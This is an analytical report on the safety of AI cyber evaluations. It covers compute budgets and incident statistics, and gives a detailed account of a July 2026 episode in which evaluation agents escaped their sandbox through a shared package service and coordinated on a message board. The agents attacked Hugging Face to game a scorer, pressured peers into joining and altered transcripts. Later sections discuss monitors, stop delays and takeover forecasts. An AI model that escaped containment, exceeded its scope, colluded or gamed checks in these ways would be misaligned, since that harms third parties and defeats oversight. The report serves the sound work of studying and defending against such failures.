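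If a score is still rising when the tokens run out, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) reports that all ten models tested on 71 capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low level and a newer version of Mythos Preview at a high one. The agents used a simple scaffold, so a better one might have raised even the scores that had levelled off.

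The compute an agent needs seems to grow with the time a task would take a person. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI also estimated the length of cyber task, in human working time, that the best models could complete 80% of the time. This length rose from about 2 hours to 14 when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens.

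More compute doesn't improve results on every evaluation. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. Gains seem to be largest in evaluations where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack, and these are also the evaluations where an agent can do the most damage.

### Why a safety judgement does not carry over to a larger budget

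An inability argument covers only the compute budget used in the tests. If an agent fails to carry out an attack with 2.5 million tokens, the evaluator has learned little about what it could do with 50 million. Similarly, an agent that finds no hole in the sandbox in an hour may find one in a day.

Longer runs also give an agent more opportunities to go out of scope. Suppose it has a 1% chance of doing so in every 10 million tokens. Over 100 million tokens, the chance is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. This assumes that the risk stays constant throughout the run, which is optimistic. Late in a run, the agent has probably tried the obvious routes, and it may be working from summaries that present guesses as facts, as in AISI's July incident. Irregular found that its incidents usually came after hundreds of steps, so shorter trial runs might have produced none of them.

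Two benchmarks measured how an agent's rate of unsafe behaviour changes as its conversation with a simulated attacker gets longer. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), the rate rose from 12% with one turn to 41% over the full conversation for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 18% to 58% for Mistral Large 3. Stronger models had lower rates, but these rose too. When *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) raised the limit from 4 turns to 10 in 180 scenarios, the unsafe rate rose from 43.3% to 49.4%. The clearest increase was in failures where errors built up over many steps, from 62.9% to 80.0%.

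Longer conversations would produce more unsafe results even if every turn carried the same small risk. To test whether an attacker's ability to adapt also matters, *BLINDSPOT* compared an attacker that responded to the agent's behaviour with one that could not see it. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe results was 22% with the responsive attacker and 11% with the other, and every other model also had a higher rate with the responsive attacker. An agent on a cyber range has no attacker steering it, but it also adjusts to feedback from its surroundings. These results make it plausible that risk grows faster than the length of a run, but they don't show how much faster.

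### More runs

Let p be the chance that an agent goes out of scope in one run. If all the runs have the same p and don't affect one another, the chance that at least one of N runs goes out of scope is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

Here 1 − p is the chance that one run stays in scope, and (1 − p)^N is the chance that all N runs do. Repeated attempts raise scores by the same formula, so an agent that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20.

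The table applies the rates from AISI's July exercise to further runs of the same exercise, assuming for now that the runs are independent.

| Models | Runs out of scope | Rate | Chance of at least one in 10 more runs | Chance of at least one in 100 more runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 57% | Over 99% |
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 90% | Over 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 25% | 94% |
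| The other five | 0 of 44 | Up to about 7% | Up to about 50% | Up to over 99% |

The last row shows no events in 44 runs, but the true rate could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate p at which the chance of n clean runs is 5%, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, the bound is close to 3/n, or about 7% for 44 runs. That figure pools five models, though. If each had an equal share, about nine runs, the upper bound for any one of them would be about 28%.

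A clean record of n runs is also weak evidence that the next n runs will be clean. If the true incident rate were at the upper bound, the next n runs would have a 95% chance of at least one incident. To be 95% confident that the next 100 runs carry at most a 1% chance of an incident, an evaluator needs about 30,000 clean runs, enough to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

Anthropic's first review found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 47,000. At that rate, 10,000 similar runs would have about a 19% chance of at least one more incident. Three events are too few to estimate a rate precisely, so the 95% interval for that chance runs from about 4% to 46%. Counting the six runs involved instead of the three incidents raises the estimate from 19% to 35%. Both estimates leave out anything the review missed, such as the fourth incident that Anthropic found in August.

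### Why the rates do not transfer

The share of runs that went out of scope was about 1,900 times higher in AISI's exercise than in Anthropic's review. AISI's figure comes from one difficult exercise with open internet access, while Anthropic's is an average over many evaluations. A third evaluator couldn't use either figure to predict what would happen in a different exercise. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* similarly concludes that the accounts OpenAI and Anthropic published don't establish how often such incidents recur.

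Changing the model can matter as much as changing the set-up. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 went out of scope about seven times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Two versions of the same model can also differ. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier version. With so few attempts, that difference could be luck. But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control technology, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. An evaluator who had called a run safe because the earlier version could not complete such an attack would have needed a new argument for the newer one.

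Tasks within a single evaluation also differ in risk. The formula then becomes 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N), with a separate chance for each run, and a few dangerous tasks can account for most of the risk. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast such risks from small samples. They estimated how likely each question was to produce a harmful answer, even when a typical answer was harmless. Then they fitted a curve to the ten riskiest questions and extended it to a larger set of questions. When they forecast the risk among 90,000 questions from a sample of 900, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

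Jones and colleagues' method could help an evaluator who plans many more runs of the same kind. It works only if the later questions come from the same source as the tested ones, so it can't predict the effect of a new model, a different sandbox or a larger token budget. They also studied single responses, and measuring a small probability for a 30-hour agent task would take far more compute.

### When runs affect one another

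The formula is wrong if several runs share a fault. Suppose that 1 batch of runs in 100 has a misconfigured sandbox, and that agents go out of scope in 20% of the runs in such a batch and in no other runs. The average rate is 0.2% per run, so for a batch of 100 runs the formula gives an 18% chance of an incident. The real chance is only about 1%, but a bad batch would produce about 20 incidents. Anthropic's four runs against one company, all in the scenario with the clashing name, were a small cluster of this kind.

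One run can also make a later one more dangerous. In AISI's exercise, agents picked up accounts and files that an earlier agent had left on GitHub. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that built on another model's progress in a target system, which saved it time and money. Evaluators can prevent some of this by restoring every simulated machine to its original state between runs, but they can't reset the public internet.

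Agents that work together can divide up a task and share what they find, which makes the group more capable than any of its members. The risk from a lone agent may therefore be almost no guide to the risk from the group. If an attack needs ten agents, p is zero for a lone agent, and the formula gives zero no matter how many runs there are. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's July evaluation had worked out how to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

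A cap on individual runs is also less effective if agents can communicate. A thousand agents with 50 million tokens each have 50 billion in total, and if they can share their results, they can use all of them for one goal. An evaluator therefore needs to limit the total compute of all agents that might communicate with one another, as well as the compute of each run.

### The dilemma of caps

A small cap reduces these risks, but a criminal with access to the same model can ignore it. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Almost any attacker could afford that, and a well-funded one could spend much more. AISI cites MirrorCode, a test from the research group Epoch in which models rebuild existing software from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens on it and made progress that earlier models could not. As prices fall, more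 people will be able to afford budgets of that size.

In the earlier inequality for deciding whether to run a test, a compute cap lowers T, the expected harm from the test. It can also lower R − R′, the harm that the developer avoids by learning the result before release. If the cap is so low that the model would fail regardless of its abilities, the result can't reveal the danger, and the test may do harm by falsely reassuring the developer.

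Evaluators can't solve the problem by replacing one long run with many short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single run with ten runs that shared the same total budget. On the software tasks in TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, splitting the largest budget raised the success rate by about 6 and 3 percentage points, respectively. With smaller totals, the single long run did better. Newer models generally gained less from splitting than older ones. The comparison did not include cyber tasks, but ten runs of 10 million tokens each would not have completed The Last Ones, even though one run of 100 million could.

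Irregular has proposed a measure that can help evaluators choose a budget: cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when the budget is too small for most attempts to succeed, falls as the budget grows, and eventually rises again as extra tokens prolong runs that have already gone wrong. Stopping near the lowest point also makes sense for safety, since an agent at a dead end has more reason to look for a route out of scope. But the most economical budget may be well below the one that shows what the model can do. An attacker intent on breaking into one particular organisation may be willing to pay far more than the average cost of a success.

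The dilemma is less severe in a closed simulation, where a long run endangers outsiders only if the containment boundary fails. Evaluators can use their largest compute budgets there and tightly cap compute for any run connected to the internet. They still have to test the boundary against an agent with the full budget.

### Staged budgets

An evaluator can start with a small compute budget and raise it in stages instead of choosing one cap. Each increase would depend on evidence from the previous stage. AISI already tests models at several budgets to see how their scores change, and evaluators could use the same runs to control risk.

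An evaluation might begin with ten runs of 2.5 million tokens each on a closed range, then move to runs of 10 million, 50 million and 100 million. Before each stage, the evaluators write down what would make them stop, such as an out-of-scope action, a failed control or more transcripts than they can review. After each stage, they look for near-misses as well as incidents, because an agent that planned to contact a stranger but ran out of tokens might do it with a larger budget.

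Evaluators should change one thing at a time: the length of the runs, their number, or whether agents can communicate. This gives them a better chance of explaining any change in the agents' behavior. They should also keep each step fairly small. Because success rates follow the logarithm of the budget, a tenfold increase has the effect of more than three doublings at once.

AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more compute still lets a model solve harder tasks. Once it doesn't, longer runs add risk and cost but little information. AISI is also working on ways to forecast performance at high budgets from runs with smaller budgets. A reliable forecast could make some of the most dangerous runs unnecessary, though it wouldn't predict whether an agent would stay in scope.

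Raising the budget in stages takes time, because long runs can last more than a day and people have to review the results before the next stage. The outside evaluators who had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not have completed many stages. If the developer supplies a new version of the model partway through, the evidence from the old version becomes much less useful, and the evaluators may have to return to a small budget. They can save some time by pausing a run at each limit, reviewing it and then continuing it instead of starting again.

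Small stages also provide weak evidence about rare events. Ten clean runs leave a 95% upper confidence bound of about 26% on the rate of out-of-scope actions. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 clean runs, and if the true rate were 1%, attempting 300 runs would carry a 95% chance of causing at least one incident. Behaviour that appears only after 50 million tokens can't show up in a stage that limits each run to 10 million, however many runs it contains. Evaluators should therefore collect this evidence on a closed range, where an out-of-scope action harms nobody.

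## The July 2026 OpenAI evaluation that reached Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI restarted cyber evaluations that it had paused to repair an internal service that agents had taken over. Within a week, agents in those evaluations had broken into Hugging Face. Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI's technical report and an investigation by Wijk and colleagues (two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research), both published on 26 August.

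### The benchmark

The agents were working on *ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark of 898 tasks based on real flaws in widely used software. Of these, 520 come from open-source programs, 193 from the Linux kernel, and 185 from V8, the JavaScript engine in Chromium-based browsers. Each task gives the agent a known flaw and a demonstration that it exists. The agent must turn this into a working attack and use that attack to retrieve a flag. Agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that they would fail if they got the flag any other way.

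Agents had read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained by cheating. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI ran no such check in its version, so an agent could have passed with the right flag even if it had cheated to get it.

A flaw in a program doesn't always give an attacker a way in. Wijk and colleagues report that the benchmark's creators estimate 30–40% of the targets are impossible to break into using the specified flaw. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%. The two figures measure different things, since an unsolved task may be possible but very hard, and a model can get credit for an impossible one by cheating.

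### The agents and their models

OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in parallel. Their token budgets varied, and many agents ran for days. Some had far more compute than OpenAI's public products offer.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the public model GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards reduced. The internal model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

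### The warnings before July

The earliest warnings came from training tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through the package service, an internal system that supplied agents with software. The attempt failed, but the agent left a file behind.

Four days later, an agent that was missing a different file left a note in the service asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had used information from the board to get onto the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access around that time.

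On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation used a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator control of the package service. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and saw that agents were using the service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

The agents carried on for another week, until their traffic crashed the service on 4 July. This time responders discovered that agents had administrator control. They rebuilt the service, blocked the flaw and removed a credential that all the agents had shared. The rebuild also erased the messages. But the incident response leaders still did not understand how important the communication between agents was, and OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July.

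Rebuilding the service could not undo what the models had learned. OpenAI had trained the internal research model during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. Agents based on that model soon found another way to leave messages when they started work on the rebuilt service.

### The intrusion and its discovery

Agents reached a public website through the rebuilt service just after midnight on 8 July, about three hours after the start of the earliest run that Wijk and colleagues examined. That evening, one agent set up what became the main message board. On 9 July, an agent broke into the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, so the agent went through the package service instead.

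The agents also took over a customer's application on the cloud service Modal and used it as a base. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Early the next morning, the same agent obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face server, and by the afternoon another was running commands on the company's production systems. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

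Agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reported that the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

The attack slowed partly because of luck. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

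Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity in its own research systems, where agents in later runs were again gaining administrator access. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored on an outside platform, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its agents' involvement, which it had discovered a week after the attack ended while investigating the later activity in its own systems.

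### What METR and Redwood Research found

Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the main message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

Agents with unsolvable tasks had the most reason to look for help. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board had never been solved by any model. Participation also rose with the amount of reasoning the agents could do.

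Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed the scorer would catch them. They tried to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts.

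OpenAI's report describes the agents as looking for solutions online. It is uncertain which of the two motives mattered more, because they overlap and the investigators did not check the classifications closely. Either way, the agents were trying to get a passing score, and the attack was unnecessary because the check it was meant to defeat did not exist.

Some agents became coordinators. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer then handed out hundreds of assignments. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with this coordinator. But the coordination was often poor. Some agents ignored requests to wait, and at least one complained that another had overwritten its work.

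Agents with little of their token budget left took risks for the others. Some experiments could crash an agent's run or destroy its chance of completing its task. Because agents near the end of their budgets had less to lose, coordinators sent recruiters to find them, and the recruiters sometimes pressed reluctant ones to go ahead. Several volunteers' runs ended early. One agent agreed to take part even though it had a very large budget left. These agents became more willing to try something reckless as they ran out of tokens, whereas an evaluator might expect them to become less dangerous.

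Very few agents declined to take part in the attack. One called the activity malicious and stayed out. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, though it had a key that would have let it, and continued the attack in other ways. A third asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering.

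Ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued, reasoning: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

### The limits of the investigation

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. Their remit did not cover the events in May or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

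The investigators agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, covering the models, instructions, sequence of events, reasoning, concealment, collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, the benchmark's role. The investigation left out several topics that METR had earlier said such an investigation could cover, including how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. No outsider has therefore publicly tested OpenAI's account of the decision on 27 June, which is one of the most important facts in the case.

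The investigators could not run the internal research model and depended on OpenAI for data. They received about 285 transcripts over their first two visits, covering only around 30% of the relevant activity. On their third and last visit they received a much larger set, and they estimate that their final data include a little over 90% of the activity on the main board. They did not discover until that visit that agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

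OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators wrote that the redactions did not affect their conclusions, except where noted. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They also acknowledged that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some decisions about the text. They stood by their findings, but investigators are not fully independent if they need the company's goodwill for their next inquiry.

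The investigators had six days to review more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. That was too much for people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The model made mistakes that they missed for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They found no evidence that it lied to them but could not rule this out. The basic counts are probably more reliable than the interpretations of motive, because the investigators could trace messages to the agents that wrote them.

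### How one weakness became a shared one

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but gave them access to the same package service. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents has a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding a route to the internet. The chance that at least one finds it is about 70%, whether or not they can communicate. Only one or two are likely to get out if they can't communicate, but if they can, the first to find the route can tell all the others.

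Communication helps even more when an attack requires several discoveries. Suppose it takes three, and each agent has a 1-in-100 chance of making each one. A lone agent then has a one-in-a-million chance of making all three, and the chance that any of 1,200 isolated agents does so is only about 0.1%. If the agents pool their results, different agents can make different discoveries, and the group is almost certain to make all three. The Hugging Face attack followed this pattern, as the agent that found the credentials was not the one that first ran commands on the company's servers.

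The agents' decisions were not independent either. Most of the agents were copies of one model with similar tasks, so an argument that persuaded one was likely to persuade many, and one agent's refusal did little to stop the others. Training had also given them a shared habit of communicating through improvised channels. OpenAI found that agents had learned to do this in rare cases, probably because they had also practised with an approved collaboration tool. In one training run, serious cases of unauthorised communication became much more common over time.

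Putting each agent in its own container therefore isn't enough to make the runs independent. Evaluators also have to look for anything that one run can change and another can read, including caches, logs and shared accounts. A simple check is to leave a harmless marker in one run and look for it from another. Giving each run its own read-only copy of the software packages would remove the route that mattered most here.

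### The premises that failed

OpenAI wrote that its controls had balanced security and usefulness, given its understanding of the threat at the time. It did not publish a safety case for the evaluation, but the events can be compared with the seven premises evaluators have commonly relied on.

| Premise | What happened |
|---|---|
| The model is too weak to do serious harm | Agents found unknown flaws and broke into a company's production systems |
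| The sandbox holds | Agents got out through a service that OpenAI had provided |
| A person supervises | Staff let a run continue after an alert, and OpenAI missed the Hugging Face attack while it was happening |
| Runs are short and cheap | Many lasted for days, and later agents reused material that earlier ones had left |
| Alignment training keeps the agent in scope | Agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and usually joined anyway |
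| The run adds little to the risk of release | OpenAI did not plan to release the model that did most of the damage |
| The information is worth the risk | The evaluation could inform safeguards, but cheating could have inflated the scores |

The failures made one another worse. The agents were skilled enough to get past the sandbox and persistent enough to exploit the opening for days, and poor supervision let them continue. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

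The premise about information is the hardest to judge. Knowing what a prototype can do may help a company secure its internal use of the model and prepare for later ones. But a scorer that checks only the flag can't distinguish an agent that solved the task from one that cheated, so successful cheating would have made the result less useful and the run more dangerous.

### Reward hacking, security failure or loss of control

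OpenAI describes the agents' behaviour as reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward by a route its developers did not intend. Its review of training supports this description. One agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program broke into the place where OpenAI kept the original, copied it and was rewarded. Cheating increased during the training runs linked to the incident, as did attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure in at least one of them.

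OpenAI also calls the incident an outlier, caused by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The scale was unusual, but the agent with the spreadsheet in May had tried to break through the same service before there was a message board to influence it. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that the prompt and scaffold from its coding product reduced attacks on out-of-scope infrastructure more than a hundredfold. With 700 attackers, a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven.

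Others put more weight on the company's conduct. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that treating the breach mainly as an alignment failure makes corporate misbehaviour look like a technical mystery and distracts from corporate liability. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects that calling AI agents "rogue" anthropomorphises them and obscures important issues.

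The facts support much of this criticism. OpenAI had warnings in May and June, and a properly closed network would have protected Hugging Face whatever the agents were trying to do. But poor security explains how the agents got out better than it explains why so many joined an attack they had recognised as out of scope.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI addressed both problems in its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, released on 21 September. The panel said the immediate lesson was that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they do. Tucker and colleagues therefore disagree with the panel partly about emphasis.

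The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents, but the incident does not show that it was unable to stop them. Staff chose not to stop the run in June, and they succeeded in stopping it when they decided to on 19 July. The panel sees the incident as evidence of how more serious losses of control could begin, but does not predict that they will.

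Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, went further in a personal essay, writing that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier. Cotra expected that within another six months, frontier agents would probably be able to keep a hidden deployment running inside an AI company, and that they might then bring in newer models and gradually gain control of the company's work.

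This forecast depends on a change in the agents' aims as well as their abilities. In July, most of their deception targeted the automated scorer, and the investigators found only weak and rare signs of attempts to hide from people. Cotra replies that the agents could easily have hidden better if they had been trying to fool people. That is plausible given what they achieved, but the incident did not test it. Failure to detect such an attempt would also be weak evidence that none had occurred. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do.

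These interpretations are compatible but call for different precautions. If the main problem was security, evaluators can rely on a closed network once they have verified it. If the main problem was reward hacking, developers also need to stop rewarding agents for cheating. The panel's concern is harder to resolve, because a boundary that held against one model may not hold against a later one that understands the safeguards and can plan around them.

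## Watching a run, stopping it and responding

When containment fails, people can still prevent harm if they stop the agent in time. They have to notice that something is wrong, decide to stop the run, and then stop it. Let N, D and S be the times these steps take, and let H be the time between the agent's first out-of-scope action and the harm. Monitoring prevents the harm only if:

N + D + S < H

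The noticing delay, N, ends when the evidence reaches someone who can act on it. The deciding delay, D, ends when somebody orders a stop. The stopping delay, S, ends when the agent and everything it has started have stopped running.

Evaluators can measure and shorten these delays, but they can't know H in advance. In the attack on Hugging Face, H was about three days. In Anthropic's PyPI incident, 15 outside systems ran the malicious package within about an hour. Evaluators therefore have to plan for the shortest plausible H. If an agent could do serious harm within seconds, for example by deleting a database, only a control that blocks the action beforehand will help.

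### The delays in 2026

| Incident | Noticing | Deciding | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | 11 days and 12 hours after agents first reached the internet | 5 hours and 34 minutes until staff began stopping runs | New runs blocked by the next day |
| AISI, July | Up to three days | Within the hour it took to stop the runs | About an hour after the alert, including the decision |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | Up to about three months | None, because the runs had ended | None |
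| Anthropic, fourth incident | About seven months | None, because the run had ended | None |

According to OpenAI's published timeline, its agents reached the internet just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July and obtained confidential data from Hugging Face about 76 hours later. The alert that led OpenAI to the agents came on 19 July, so detection alone took more than three times as long as the agents took to obtain the data. By then, Hugging Face had itself already ended the attack.

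The 11-day figure also leaves out the alert on 27 June. OpenAI noticed quickly that time, but the on-call staff let the run continue, a mistake that better detection would not have prevented.

Slow decisions also caused harm on 19 July. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first stopped runs, agents read 956 stored secrets from OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An agent with such credentials might be able to interfere with the monitoring, which would make every later response even slower.

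In all four runs against the company with the shared name, the model wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, so a monitor reading that reasoning during the runs could have raised an alarm. A review months later can't stop a run, but it can help the victims and uncover a shared fault. For example, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same contractor had built all four evaluations in which Claude models reached the internet.

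The table includes only incidents that somebody found. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. If so, escapes typically take longer to notice than these cases suggest.

### What evaluators can watch

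Network traffic shows which outside systems an agent contacts. An agent can't easily avoid leaving traces there, and a simple rule can check them without any understanding of the agent's plan. Blocked connections are also useful evidence. OpenAI's network controls blocked one on 9 July, more than a day before the first theft of data from Hugging Face, so an alarm on it could have given staff time to act. Traffic is less informative when an evaluator has allowed open internet access, because a visit to a software site may be a download or the start of an attack.

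A monitor can check an agent's tool calls, such as commands and web requests, before they take effect, which can reduce the noticing delay to almost nothing. OpenAI's coding product has an optional mode in which a second model reviews actions that need elevated permissions and either blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. The agents in the Hugging Face attack ran without this reviewer, but preliminary tests on runs from the attack indicate that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

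An agent's written reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. OpenAI found that its agents were very explicit in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automated scorer. The AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that newer models are harder to monitor this way, so a safety case shouldn't depend on written reasoning alone.

Spending is a cruder signal, but it is easy to track without reading transcripts. A sudden rise in token use may mean that an agent is stuck, that it has started other agents, or that someone has stolen its key. A spending alert might have exposed the theft of METR's key much sooner. Many harmful actions cost almost nothing, however, so normal spending is no evidence that a run is safe.

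All of these signals depend on records that the agent can't change. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its scorers and monitors used. But agents had altered some of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received, so evaluators should keep a separate copy of the records outside the agents' reach.

### Monitoring built for the evaluation

General security monitoring looks for signs of intrusion anywhere in an organisation, such as one machine probing many others. In a cyber evaluation, the agent is supposed to behave this way towards its simulated targets, so when OpenAI's responders traced the June alert to an evaluation, they had a possible innocent explanation for activity that would have been alarming elsewhere.

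A monitor built for the evaluation checks each action against the run's scope. It has a list of the simulated machines, the permitted connections and the run's limits, so it can distinguish an attack on the target from an attack on a third party's server. It can also identify which run to stop.

AISI had only the general kind in July, and the agents' fake identities and messages in the days before 28 July did not set off an alert. OpenAI already had a suitable tool in its monitoring of written reasoning, but it had concentrated on employees' use of coding agents and wasn't monitoring research workloads like the evaluation, where its agents had the fewest safeguards.

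Even a good monitor produces false alarms. Suppose one catches every run that goes out of scope and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review, it would raise about 1,410 false alarms, or 235 for each of the six runs that had reached real organisations. People who see that many may start to dismiss them, as METR's staff did with spurious errors. Evaluators can reduce the problem by reserving urgent alerts for clear breaches of scope, such as a connection to an address outside the allowlist.

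Human reviewers can't read everything either. Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers relied almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models under test because of the volume of data. The US agencies warn against relying on AI monitors alone. An AI monitor can also be biased in favor of the agent, as the model that Wijk and colleagues used to review transcripts often was.

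### The changes OpenAI and AISI announced

In August, OpenAI said it was extending its monitoring of written reasoning and actions to training and evaluations of its frontier models. It aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The monitors alert security and research staff, with a target of 30 minutes.

OpenAI's most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. It is also developing a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page, and tools to stop every run of a given type at once.

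The first 30 minutes start when the monitor surfaces the activity, which may be some time after the agent acted. The two periods together allow about an hour between the monitor's finding and the pause. That would have been fast enough to interrupt the attack on Hugging Face, but too slow to keep a package like the one on PyPI from reaching strangers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* cites Hugging Face's count of roughly 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days. At that pace, agents would take about 300 actions in an hour.

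AISI announced monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen. Blocking would remove the delay of deciding how to respond to any action the monitor recognises. AISI also began auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour.

These announcements described aims and did not include measured response times. OpenAI estimated in retrospect that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but an attack is easier to detect after studying it. AISI has since resumed most of its evaluations with tighter internet controls, but that doesn't show how well its monitoring works. It remains unclear how quickly either system catches a new kind of behaviour.

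### Supervising without teaching the agent

Lu proposes that several supervisors assess an action before the agent can take it. They may be people, AI systems or both, and each has a record of the agent's task, permissions and actions so far. One might check whether publishing a software package is within scope, while another considers who could download it. They assess the action separately before comparing views, so that the first opinion doesn't sway the rest. Fixed rules then determine whether the action goes ahead or needs human approval.

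Assessing an action more than once takes time and computing power, so Lu advises evaluators to decide in advance which actions need it. The supervisors also need to be different enough to make different mistakes, because several copies of the same model may all accept the same bad argument, as many of OpenAI's agents did.

Lu also proposes silent monitoring, which keeps the monitor's findings from the agent. A capable agent that learns what evaluators are watching for may change its behaviour or hide its abilities, making the test less informative and the agent harder to supervise. The monitor therefore collects records through a one-way channel and reports only to the evaluators or to controls they have authorised.

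The two patterns conflict because an agent learns something when a supervisor blocks its action. In a closed simulation, evaluators can let a suspicious action proceed and watch what follows, provided that the outer boundary still holds. They cannot do this on the open internet, where the next action could harm a stranger. Evaluators therefore need good isolation before they can observe bad behaviour without interrupting it.

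### Why stopping the agent may not be enough

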